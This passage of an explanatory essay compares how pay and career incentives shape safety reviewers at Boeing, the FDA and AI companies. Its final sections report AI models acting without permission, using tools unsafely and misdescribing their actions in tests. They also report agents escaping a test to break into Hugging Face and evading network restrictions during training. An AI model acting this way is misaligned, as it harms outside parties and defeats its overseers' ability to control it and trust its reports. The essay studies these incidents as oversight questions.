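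The panel thought these changes had reduced but not removed the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Salaries and *furlough ranking*, the order in which a company would send employees home without pay, were still concerns. Some unit members said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not asked for. These accounts do not prove retaliation, since managers reassign engineers for many reasons, and the panel did not report how many people had these experiences. But other unit members will probably hear the same accounts, and may be less willing to refuse an approval even without proof of retaliation.

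Some engineers had new supervisors only "on paper". They told the panel that they had little or no contact with these supervisors and still reported to their old ones. Boeing's written procedures also still described the old structure.

Boeing's annual audit of its unit members had a similar weakness. The FAA requires the audit to assess how well each engineer performs delegated work, and Boeing let the engineer's company supervisor take part, even though that supervisor could also influence the engineer's pay and career. The panel advised Boeing and the FAA to consider excluding people outside the unit from the audit. The Navy made much the same mistake as Boeing when it consulted the old rater after *Mabe*.

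The panel also found weaknesses in how safety concerns were reported. Managers who controlled pay, promotion and discipline could also be responsible for investigating reports, including those from their own staff. Boeing had set up a confidential reporting system called Speak Up in 2019, but employees doubted that it kept them anonymous. Most preferred to tell their manager, which can work well if the manager is sympathetic but helps little if the complaint is about the manager.

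Efforts to protect unit members also made some engineers reluctant to discuss whether a design complied, because a heated conversation could look like interference. If designers stop consulting unit members, they may discover a flaw only when the design is nearly finished and expensive to change. Boeing could reduce this risk by making clear that unit members may give advice and that colleagues may argue with them, as long as the argument does not affect anyone's pay or career.

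The panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether its reforms were working, and Boeing did not supply any. Interviews at the FAA showed that its managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either. Even if a unit member withstood pressure from Boeing, FAA managers could therefore still side with the company.

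Boeing replied that it had taken "important steps to foster a safety culture" but that "there is more work to do", according to Skift's *Boeing's Safety Culture Falls Short, FAA Expert Panel Says*. In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, and said in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it was tracking each one to completion.

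### Product safety in executives' bonuses

Boeing's executive pay can indirectly affect unit members, because senior executives set the deadlines that unit members' managers try to meet. The FAA panel examined the executives' annual bonus for 2022, in which a score for operational performance made up 15% of the target. Product safety accounted for a third of that score, or 5% of the target. Boeing's performance on its measures raised the payout to 116% of the target, so product safety contributed only about 4% of the final bonus.

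Tying a larger share of executives' bonuses to product safety would give them more reason to care about it, but only if Boeing could measure safety well. Serious accidents are rare, so a company may count activities instead. For example, Boeing measured its safety training by how many employees had completed a course, not by whether they had learned anything. Its long-term incentive plan required executives to complete the same kind of training. If a larger safety bonus depended on counts like these, executives could earn it without making an aircraft any safer.

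In 2020 Boeing's board also gave itself the power to take back incentive pay from executives who broke a safety rule or negligently supervised someone who did, if the violation could seriously harm Boeing, its customers or the public. This could discourage executives from ignoring a known breach. But the board can use this power only if someone violated a law, a regulation or company policy. If the MAX complied with the regulations, as Boeing and the FAA suggested, the board might not have been able to take back pay from the executives responsible for the plane.

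### Would government engineers do better?

The simplest way to remove Boeing's influence over unit members would be to have government employees do their work, but money is one obstacle. The U.S. Congress authorized $27 million a year from 2021 to 2023 for the FAA to recruit and keep engineers, inspectors and other experts. At an assumed $200,000 a year each in pay and overheads, that would cover 135 people. Replacing 1,000 unit members at the same rate would cost $200 million a year. The real figure might be lower, since many unit members spend only part of their time on delegated work, but the FAA also oversees other manufacturers.

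Expertise is a more serious obstacle. The panel reported that Boeing and the FAA were both losing experienced people and struggling to replace them. An engineer who moved from Boeing to the government would gradually lose touch with the company's latest designs. Government engineers would still rely on Boeing for much of their information, and the disputes over the rudder cables and lightning protection suggest that managers sympathetic to the manufacturer could overrule them.

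There is therefore a strong case for using insiders, but their product managers don't need to control their pay. Boeing could keep unit members on its staff while an office separate from its aircraft programs set their salaries, ranked them for furlough and assessed their delegated work. The FAA could go further by collecting a fee from manufacturers and paying unit members itself, much as the researchers in Gujarat paid auditors from a central pool. The researchers also assigned auditors at random, but doing so with unit members would sacrifice the detailed knowledge that makes them useful.

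Separate pay would not remove every incentive. Many unit members will want to return to design work or become managers at Boeing, and the people who decide on those moves will remember an inconvenient refusal to approve a design. Separating their careers completely would solve this, but it would also isolate unit members further. Some members working outside Washington state already felt cut off from colleagues and poorly supported. Over time, unit members could become outsiders who know the design no better than a government engineer would.

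Regularly rechecking unit members' findings would let them stay close to the design while making it harder for anyone to profit from a weak approval. The Act requires the FAA to audit each company's unit at least once every seven years and to assign its own specialists to advise and monitor Boeing's unit members. The MAX went from the first delegation of tasks to certification in about four years, so an entire certification could fall between two audits. The FAA's specialists could also independently repeat a random sample of findings on every new aircraft, including approvals that nobody had questioned.

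Reviewers would have to test the assumptions behind the company engineers' findings as well as the calculations. If a company's analysis assumes that pilots will recognize a fault within a few seconds, a second engineer who makes the same assumption will approve the same design. Putting ordinary airline pilots in a simulator, without telling them which fault to expect, would be a much better check.

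## Drug reviewers working to deadlines

The scientists who review new medicines in the United States are government employees at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so no manufacturer can cut their pay or move them to another job. They earn the same salary whether they recommend approving a drug or refusing it, and FDA ethics rules bar them from owning shares in drug companies. But fees from those companies finance about 70% of the FDA's drug program, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, and in return the agency has accepted deadlines.

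### Fees in return for speed

Congress introduced the fees in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 so that the FDA could hire more reviewers. In 1997 it shortened the deadline for standard reviews to 10 months and kept the 6-month deadline for priority drugs, as Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) explains. The FDA promised to decide 90% of applications on time. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

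No law requires the FDA to meet the deadlines. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the agency negotiates its targets with the industry before each renewal. If the fees lapsed, the FDA could not pay many of its reviewers. So reviewers have a reason to help the agency finish on time, although they gain nothing from approving a particular drug.

A company pays its fee when it applies, and the FDA can meet the deadline by refusing a drug as easily as by approving it. In this respect the deadlines resemble the immigration judges' completion targets. The deadlines can still affect the decision. A reviewer who has a doubt in the ninth month may want to ask for another analysis. If there is no time for one, the reviewer must either refuse a drug that may be good or approve it despite the doubt.

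Some reviewers also have a personal reason to care what the industry thinks of them. Newsday reported in February 2026 that some could not work on certain projects because they were interviewing for jobs at drug companies. Taking them off those projects prevents the most obvious conflict, but reviewers who hope to apply next year still have a reason to please a possible employer. It is hard to say whether this makes them more lenient or stricter, since a company may prefer to hire someone known for being thorough.

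### Approvals in the last two months

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two medical colleagues, Zucker and Avorn, looked for signs that the deadlines had made approvals less safe. They used the approval times of new drugs that the FDA had reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After the deadlines came in, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. Carpenter and his colleagues then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

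They used three signs of safety problems: the drug left the market for safety reasons, it later received a *black-box warning* (the most serious kind that the FDA puts on a label), or the manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of it, such as a particular strength of tablet. The last is the weakest measure, because companies also drop products that sell badly.

| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
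|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| Black-box warning | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling a form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The estimates are large but very imprecise. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, odds 5.5 times as high would mean a withdrawal rate of about 10%, with a confidence interval from under 3% to about 36%.

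FDA staff challenged the data in a letter to the journal that July, and Carpenter and colleagues published a correction. The table's figures come from the original article, so they are a poor guide to the size of any effect. Withdrawals are so rare that moving one or two drugs across a deadline could change the first estimate considerably.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again found that approvals piled up before deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. One possible reason, suggested by records from the FDA's advisory committees (panels of outside experts), is that deadlines cut short the discussion late in a review and make it harder for the agency to communicate risks.

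The bunching is the most secure of these findings. The link with safety problems is plausible because it appeared again in the later work, but that work had the same lead author and is not an independent replication. The drugs were also not assigned to deadlines at random. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them may reach the last two months, and they might have caused more safety problems on any schedule. If difficulty alone explained the link, drugs approved after the deadline should have had even more problems, but the 2008 study found that drugs given more time did better. However, the FDA had sent some of those drugs back, and the manufacturers may have fixed the problems or supplied better evidence before reapplying.

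### Deaths that nobody can trace to a delay

A slower review can also lead to deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disease kills 10,000 people a year, and that a new drug would save 1,000 of them but kill 50 others through a side effect. If the FDA approves the drug, doctors can report many of the 50 deaths, and the families can hire lawyers and talk to reporters. If it delays the drug for a year, there are 950 more deaths on net. Nobody can identify the 1,000 people the drug would have saved, because they die of the same disease as the other 9,000.

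An official judged by visible outcomes will hear much more about harmful approvals than about harmful delays. The Independent's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil* notes that officials who approve a drug can be drawn into investigations or lawsuits if unexpected side effects emerge. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner in the mid-1970s, complained that congressional committees had often investigated approvals but that he could not find one that had investigated a failure to approve.

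A short calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Let p be the chance that a drug is dangerous, H the harm from approving it if it is, and D the harm from delaying it if it is safe. Approval is the better choice when

p × H < (1 − p) × D

Suppose H is four times D. A reviewer who gives full weight to both harms should then approve whenever p is below 20%. The table shows how this threshold changes if a reviewer gives one of the harms only a tenth of its full weight.

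| Harm the reviewer feels | Approves if the chance of danger is below |
|---|---|
| All of both | 20% |
| All the harm from approving, a tenth of the harm from delaying | about 2% |
| A tenth of the harm from approving, all the harm from delaying | about 71% |

The FDA reviewer in the second row is blamed for side effects and never for delay. This reviewer would refuse a drug with a 10% chance of being dangerous. Nine in ten such refusals would block a safe drug, which is too cautious even given how bad the tenth case would be. The reviewer in the third row works for the seller and hears about every lost sale, while strangers bear most of the harm. This reviewer would approve a product with a 50% chance of being dangerous. Both may be honest, read the same evidence and reason correctly from what their incentives make them care about. Moving a reviewer from the company to the government can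 therefore replace too much leniency with too much caution.

Patients who know that a drug exists, and that they may die before the FDA approves it, can make a delay as vivid as a side effect. In 1988 AIDS activists, many of whom had the disease, demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to treatments. Families of people with rare disorders also lobby for particular drugs, but people who will develop a disease next year cannot organize in this way.

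Harm from a useless drug is harder to see than harm from a dangerous one, because a patient who gets worse on an ineffective medicine looks like any other patient with the disease. Gioino (2026), in *‘Usually everybody loves money’*, recalls the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, which the FDA approved even though its outside advisers had found no convincing evidence that it worked. Fear of visible victims does little to stop reviewers from approving ineffective drugs.

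Occasionally a reviewer can learn that a refusal was right. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly refused to clear the sedative thalidomide despite pressure from the company that wanted to sell it. Doctors discovered that it had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in countries that had allowed it, and President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal. If every regulator had refused the drug, nobody would have known how much harm she had prevented.

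User fees and deadlines push the FDA towards speed, while fear of blame for side effects pushes it towards caution. These pressures may not balance each other, because a deadline gives every reviewer less time, including those who already decide too quickly, and gives a frightened reviewer no better reason to approve a good drug.

### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, introduced a much faster kind of review. Companies whose drugs served certain national priorities could receive a voucher for a decision in one to two months. Under the plan described in TechTarget's *FDA voucher program expedites high-need drug approvals*, a company would submit its manufacturing details and draft label at least 60 days before the rest of the application, and experts from across the agency would meet for a single day to discuss the drug. The FDA could take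 longer if trial results were ambiguous or the application was unusually complex.

Submitting material early saves time without reducing the time reviewers have. But some staff working on an anti-obesity pill said they were told they could skip certain regulatory steps to meet the deadline, according to The Independent's *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program*. Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, said the FDA could not do its usual detailed review in one or two months. A spokesman for the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, replied that the program put "gold standard scientific review" first. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*.

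The program also took the final decision away from the people who had studied the data. Heads of the FDA's drug offices normally approve drugs in consultation with a team of reviewers. Under the voucher program, a committee of senior leaders voted instead, and the reviewers had no vote, according to another Associated Press report in Newsday. The White House announced vouchers for companies that agreed to cut their prices, which gave the administration a political interest in some of the drugs. Richard Pazdur, a former director of the FDA's drug center, said the firewall between political appointees and review decisions had been breached (Sutter, 2026, *Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Program Reflects US FDA Review Politicization, Pazdur Says*).

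Dan Troy, the FDA's top lawyer under President George W. Bush, defended the program's legality to the Associated Press, saying federal law gives a commissioner broad discretion over how the agency handles reviews. He may be right about the law, but protecting a reviewer's pay and career does little for patients if someone else can make the decision without answering the reviewer's objections.

The leaders sometimes opposed approval. The FDA delayed two drugs in the program, partly over safety concerns that included a patient's death, and rejected another. Vinay Prasad, then its chief scientist, overruled staff to reject several experimental treatments. BioSpace's *FDA’s new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many ‘uncomfortable’* reports that an FDA memorandum confirmed that a former acting head of the drug center interfered in the review of Tzield, a diabetes drug. The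 drug's manufacturer had reportedly asked to give up its voucher because of the interference. Political control can evidently lead the agency to block drugs wrongly as well as to clear them wrongly.

The FDA awarded no vouchers after Makary left in May 2026, and in November Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the program. By then the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers, five of them since his departure, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. An FDA spokesperson told BioSpace that work under the program was "ongoing" and that career staff were evaluating the remaining applications. In *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative*, Kuntz (2026) reports that the program brought several approvals forward by eight months or more, which could help patients if the drugs are good.

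Twelve drugs are too few to tell whether the short reviews were safe. If the FDA normally withdraws 2% of new drugs, the chance that all twelve will stay on the market is about 78%. If hurried reviews raised the withdrawal rate to 10%, that chance would still be about 28%.

### Bonuses for finishing early

For more than thirty years the FDA had promised the industry fast reviews without paying individual reviewers for speed. In February 2026 Makary told staff that the agency would start paying them for it. He said it could drop the payments if staff didn't like them, but that "usually everybody loves money." Choudhury and S K reported for Reuters that, according to a person familiar with the plans, reviewers could earn several thousand dollars a quarter for high-quality work finished ahead of schedule. The scheme was due to begin on 1 April in the FDA's two main review centers, with the first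 payments around August.

The FDA confirmed the pilot to Gioino and said it would not change the review criteria or the evidence required. Officials told staff that payments would depend on "weighted time savings" by employees and their teams, and on ratings of the quality and complexity of their work. One of their slides said the program valued speed, "but never at the expense of quality".

Whether this is true depends on the quality ratings. The scheme raises Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem, because the FDA can count days exactly, but a supervisor has to judge from the file whether a review was careful. If most reviews receive a good rating, who gets the money will depend on the number of days saved. The supervisors also work for an agency with deadlines to meet, so they may be reluctant to mark down a colleague who finishes early.

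The bonus did not openly reward approval. But if refusing a drug takes longer to justify than approving it, a reward for speed would favor approval, as it may have done among disability judges. It is less clear which decision the bonus favored at the FDA, because reviewers must agree on a drug's label with the company before approving it, but can postpone that work if they refuse. The bonus most clearly discouraged reviewers from asking extra questions that would delay either decision.

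It is unclear whether any reviewer has received a bonus. When Makary left, the health department said his reforms would continue, but BioSpace's *Makary’s reforms will live on at FDA even as leadership turns over* does not mention the bonuses among them. The department has been changing its other awards in a similar way. Federal News Network's *HHS shrinks cash awards for top performers* (2026) reports that the department was shifting money from awards based on annual ratings to "special act" awards, many for improving efficiency or finding waste.

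Makary was facing a real staff shortage, since the FDA's drug and biologics centers had lost about 20% of their employees in a year. With the same deadlines and fewer people, each reviewer has less time for each drug even without a bonus. The agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Filling them would take longer than announcing a bonus, but it could shorten reviews without giving reviewers a financial reason to ask fewer questions.

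## Safety staff inside AI companies

The FDA bars its reviewers from owning shares in drug companies, but the people at AI companies who judge whether a new model is safe enough to release usually receive part of their pay in their employer's shares. Like Boeing's unit members, they work for the business they check, but they make decisions on behalf of the company rather than a regulator.

Safety staff get most of their authority from policies that the companies wrote for themselves. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve policies included some kind of internal or external oversight, and nine set conditions under which the company would halt plans to deploy a model.

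### Who decides on a release

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and the proposed safeguards. It then judges how much risk remains and recommends whether to deploy, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its leaders can approve or reject the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, oversees these decisions. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair in 2024, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left it. In an agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025, OpenAI accepted that the committee could halt a release.

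The Safety Advisory Group can therefore recommend a refusal but cannot impose one, and it may not see every case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release, but states only that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the group.

The reporting lines below the group changed in the summer of 2026, though accounts differ on how much. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), a spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, different senior staff are responsible for different dangers,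 and nobody appears to have lost a job. This may put reviewers closer to the experts they need, but it could also leave nobody below Jain looking at all of a model's risks together. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reported in August that the company was preparing a new version of its framework, so the arrangement may change again.

Anthropic has a single named post, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 2025 version of its policy, this officer and the chief executive made the final decision on whether a model needed stronger safeguards and whether to deploy it, then informed the board. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, is a co-founder and the chief science officer. He knows the technology well, but a founder has much more to lose from a fall in the company's value than an ordinary reviewer would.

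Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. An April 2026 update clarifies that the company is free to pause even when the policy does not require it. A reviewer who asks for such a pause has to persuade the chief executive that it is wise, which is harder than pointing to a rule that requires it.

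Some people with less at stake can check these decisions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small body of outsiders who can elect some of the company's directors. Anthropic designed it to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Since April 2026, the trustees have been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve or reject its choice of reviewer, according to Anthropic's (2026) record of changes to the policy. Anthropic must also brief them regularly. The trustees can use these powers to question a report, but not to stop a release themselves.

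Google DeepMind relies on councils of senior staff. Under its 2025 framework, a model that reaches a dangerous level of ability needs approval from an internal governance body before general release. These bodies included the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, and the Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer. Google has published little about who could overrule them.

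### What outsiders cannot see

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, does not cover how the company pays, rates or removes the people who review its models. None of the three companies appears to have published whether a reviewer's bonus depends on launch dates, who writes the reviewer's annual assessment, or what grounds a manager would need to reassign a reviewer. Job advertisements show that safety staff receive equity, but not how much.

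The public knows much more about how the Navy rated its judges than about how AI companies rate their safety reviewers, because convicted sailors appealed and the courts took evidence. Congress ordered the inquiry that asked Boeing's unit members about furlough rankings. Nobody has yet examined an AI company's reviewers in this way. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the safety of its testing, and that case could make some internal documents public. But the state complains that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

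### Cash instead of shares

In 2024 Adam Scholl proposed that AI companies pay their risk evaluators in cash to avoid a conflict of interest. He argued that nearly everyone at these companies receives a large part of their pay in equity, including the people who decide whether a model is safe to build and release. The equity will probably lose value if the company stops building and releasing models, so the people who are supposed to raise the alarm could lose a great deal of money by doing so.

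One participant in the discussion that followed guessed that a mid-level researcher at a large AI company earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Suppose this researcher holds shares worth $2 million. A short delay that lowers the company's value by 2% would cost them $40,000. A finding that forces the company to stop developing advanced models, and halves its value, would cost them $1 million. So the incentive to approve is strongest for the decisions that matter most. For routine delays, it may be weak, or the incentive may even favor delay, as it did on the morning Anthropic's shares rose after it announced a pause.

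Scholl's proposal goes further than the European pay rules for banks' control staff, under which senior risk officers still receive part of their bonuses in shares.

### An alarm that costs the person who raises it

Not everyone in the discussion thought cash was clearly better. If evaluators own shares, raising an alarm costs them money, so colleagues have more reason to believe they mean it. An invented example shows when this argument works. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous. Evaluators paid in cash raise the alarm for 90% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones. Evaluators with shares are more reluctant, and raise it for 60% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones.

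| Out of 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous | Paid in cash | Paid in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms about dangerous models | 90 | 60 |
| Alarms about safe models | 180 | 45 |
| Chance that a model is dangerous after an alarm | 33% | 57% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous without an alarm | 1.4% | 4.5% |

An alarm from a shareholder is better evidence of danger, but only because shareholders raise alarms less often. They miss 40 dangerous models, while evaluators paid in cash miss 10. Which group is more useful depends on how the company responds to alarms. If its leaders hold back any model with more than a 20% chance of being dangerous, the evaluators paid in cash will stop 90 dangerous models and the shareholders will stop 60. If the leaders hold back a model only when it is more likely than not to be dangerous, they will ignore every alarm from the evaluators paid in cash and act only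 on alarms from shareholders.

The argument for shares therefore assumes leaders who demand a great deal of proof. A critic replied that evaluators should estimate the risk as objectively as they can, and that the company should then take the action it had chosen in advance for that level of risk. If the company's response depends on how much an evaluator lost by speaking up, the critic said, its system for managing risk is broken. The participant who had raised the argument accepted this but did not expect any company to have a working system soon, partly because it is hard to choose the right actions in advance. That participant nevertheless concluded that companies should pay risk evaluators in cash.

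Another argument for giving evaluators shares is that employees may accept a costly refusal more readily from someone who is paid as they are than from someone who seems to belong to a rival camp of safety advocates. Boeing's experience gives this some support, since some unit members felt isolated from other engineers. But Boeing had also changed whom they reported to and how colleagues could talk to them. A company can pay evaluators differently without separating them from their colleagues, who do not ordinarily see one another's pay.

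### Deciding who counts as an evaluator

Even if a company pays its testers in cash, the executives who can overrule them will still own shares, usually far more than a tester would. An unbiased tester's report is not much use if a chief executive with a large stake reads it and approves the model anyway. Paying everyone in cash would deal with this but would be expensive. At the salaries guessed above, replacing equity with cash would cost about $570 million a year for 1,000 staff. For 50 evaluators it would cost about $28 million, which a large AI company could easily afford.

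The company would then have to say who the 50 are. Many people contribute to a risk assessment, such as the researcher who builds a test, the engineer who runs it and the manager who decides which results to report. One reply was that a company ought to know who is responsible for its risk assessments in any case, and that one unable to list them probably has a bigger problem than how it pays them. Some engineers would also refuse to join the evaluators for a year because they might have to give up a share grant.

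Participants also suggested tying evaluators' pay to results. One proposed paying them nothing until credible evidence proved them right, then awarding them a huge prize. Others objected that this would exclude anyone who needed an income, and that people without a proper salary often get something else in return for their work, possibly from someone with other aims. An evaluator may also never be able to prove a warning right if the company heeds it, which is known as the problem of selective labels. Another participant imagined "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to improve the world safely and on a massive scale. That would remove the reward for a reckless launch, but employees might wait decades for the money, and somebody would have to decide when the world had improved enough.

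### An employee who kept his equity

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in 2025 to work on the character of its models, publicly discussed his equity in the company. His job was not to approve releases, but he thought the conflict of interest was real for anyone who influenced how the company weighed safety against commercial success, and above all for its leaders. He thought equity might bias people's beliefs, for instance about how dangerous a model is, or lead people who see the danger clearly to put shareholders' interests ahead of the world's.

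Carlsmith wrote that refusing the equity would remove much of the conflict of interest, though not all of it, since someone paid only in cash may also avoid annoying their employer. He added that refusing would let outsiders see that this particular bias was absent. He weighed these benefits against the good he could do by donating the money and against personal reasons such as security, freedom in later career choices and the ability to help his family. He decided to accept the equity for the time being and to reconsider as he learned more about the job. He acknowledged that he would have the conflict even before he owned any shares, because he would receive them if he stayed long enough.

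Carlsmith's reasoning shows why companies cannot leave it to individual safety staff to refuse equity. Each employee who refuses gives up a large sum for a small gain in the company's overall judgement. Carlsmith pointed out that pressing safety staff to take voluntary pay cuts could make safety jobs less attractive than jobs making models more capable, especially to good researchers who care about both safety and money. A company that replaced shares with cash of equal value would avoid this.

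### When employees can sell

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and OpenAI was preparing to do the same. Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, so most of their wealth may be in shares they can't readily sell. After the company goes public and any initial ban on selling ends, they can sell on the stock market.

This lets a reviewer escape the conflict by selling their shares, because they then no longer lose money when the price falls. But AI companies, like most technology companies, grant shares that *vest*, meaning that the employee earns them gradually over several years. A reviewer cannot sell unvested shares, whose value still depends on the company's success. A listing also lets reviewers see the share price every day, which makes the financial cost of an unpopular decision easier to imagine.

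Insider-trading law also generally bars a reviewer who knows that a model has failed its safety tests from selling shares before the public finds out, so the reviewers with the most serious conflict may be unable to sell. American securities rules partly solve this by letting employees schedule sales in advance, when they have no inside information. A company could ask each reviewer to schedule sales for soon after their shares vest. The reviewer would still have unvested shares, but the company could replace those with cash when the reviewer takes the job.

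Shares also give reviewers at some companies a stronger financial incentive to avoid delays than reviewers at others. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, earns most of its money from advertising and other established businesses, so delaying one model would probably affect its share price only modestly. A similar delay could affect the value of OpenAI or Anthropic far more.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

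Equity can also give an employer power over people who have already left. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity that had already vested, which in many cases was worth more than everything else they owned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned that April and refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's wealth. The company's documents also let it exclude former employees from the sales where they could cash out their equity, so it could make the equity nearly worthless without cancelling it.

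Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature. Later that month, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticize it.

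The provision could have kept people quiet for years even if Altman was right that OpenAI had never used it, because employees only had to believe that the company might. It also gave reviewers who had no plans to leave soon a reason not to antagonise the company, if they expected to need its goodwill at the next share sale. Cash already paid gives an employer no such hold, which strengthens the case for paying reviewers in cash regardless of how shares affect their judgement.

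### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's safety staff had enough influence in September 2026 to help stop a launch. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, and OpenAI abandoned the release a day before its annual developer conference.

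Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that, in tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or described its actions inaccurately. It had also improved in a way that customers would like. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that it was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was finished. OpenAI planned to investigate what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model.

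The decision is good evidence that bad results in safety tests can outweigh a launch date at OpenAI. Jain, who explained it to the press, clearly had some part in it. But the published accounts do not mention whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the refusal, whether any executive argued for release, or how close the decision was. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether everybody supported the refusal or a few reviewers won it against strong opposition.

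The decision also tells us little about what reviewers stood to gain or lose. The faults that Jain described would worry a sales manager too, because a business that gives an agent a long task needs a truthful report of what it did. The timing also made a bad launch unusually risky, so a reviewer who wanted to please the company might well have recommended waiting. In July, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 20 September, an agent in training got around the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had meanwhile opened an investigation.

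A decision about an earlier model had the opposite result. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published at the start of September, announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest level of danger in cybersecurity. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. The reviewers may have been right that the safeguards were sufficient, and releasing a dangerous model with protections does not by itself show bias. But the two cases suggest that a reviewer's finding has the most influence when nobody can offer a quick way to launch anyway.

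To learn how OpenAI's incentives affect its safety reviewers, an investigator would need to know about the models that passed review. If reviewers had doubts about ten models and OpenAI shelved one, the public would hear only about that one. An investigator would also want to know how the reviewers were rated at their next assessment. In an annual review, OpenAI may treat the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra as a routine success or as the reason a team missed its target.

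### A review that comes before the launch but after the harm

California's lawsuit is more critical of OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth and fast development ahead of safety (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company had found, and that it had published a detailed report and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

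Whatever the court decides, the models were still experimental when they attacked Hugging Face, so a reviewer who could only refuse a public release would have had no chance to intervene. Drug reviewers and aircraft engineers can prevent most of the harm they worry about by withholding approval, because a drug in a warehouse or an aircraft on the ground does little damage. An AI model, however, can do harm while its developers are still testing it. OpenAI's new requirement for a safety review at each stage is therefore important, but it also gives reviewers more occasions to delay colleagues whose work depends on running the next experiment.

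OpenAI says that its pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other companies apply similar standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards so that more cautious companies would not fall behind. This would serve OpenAI's interests, but it would also help reviewers everywhere. A reviewer's refusal does less harm to a company's competitive position if its competitors must meet the same standard, so managers have less reason to resent the reviewer.

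### Protection for employees who report a danger

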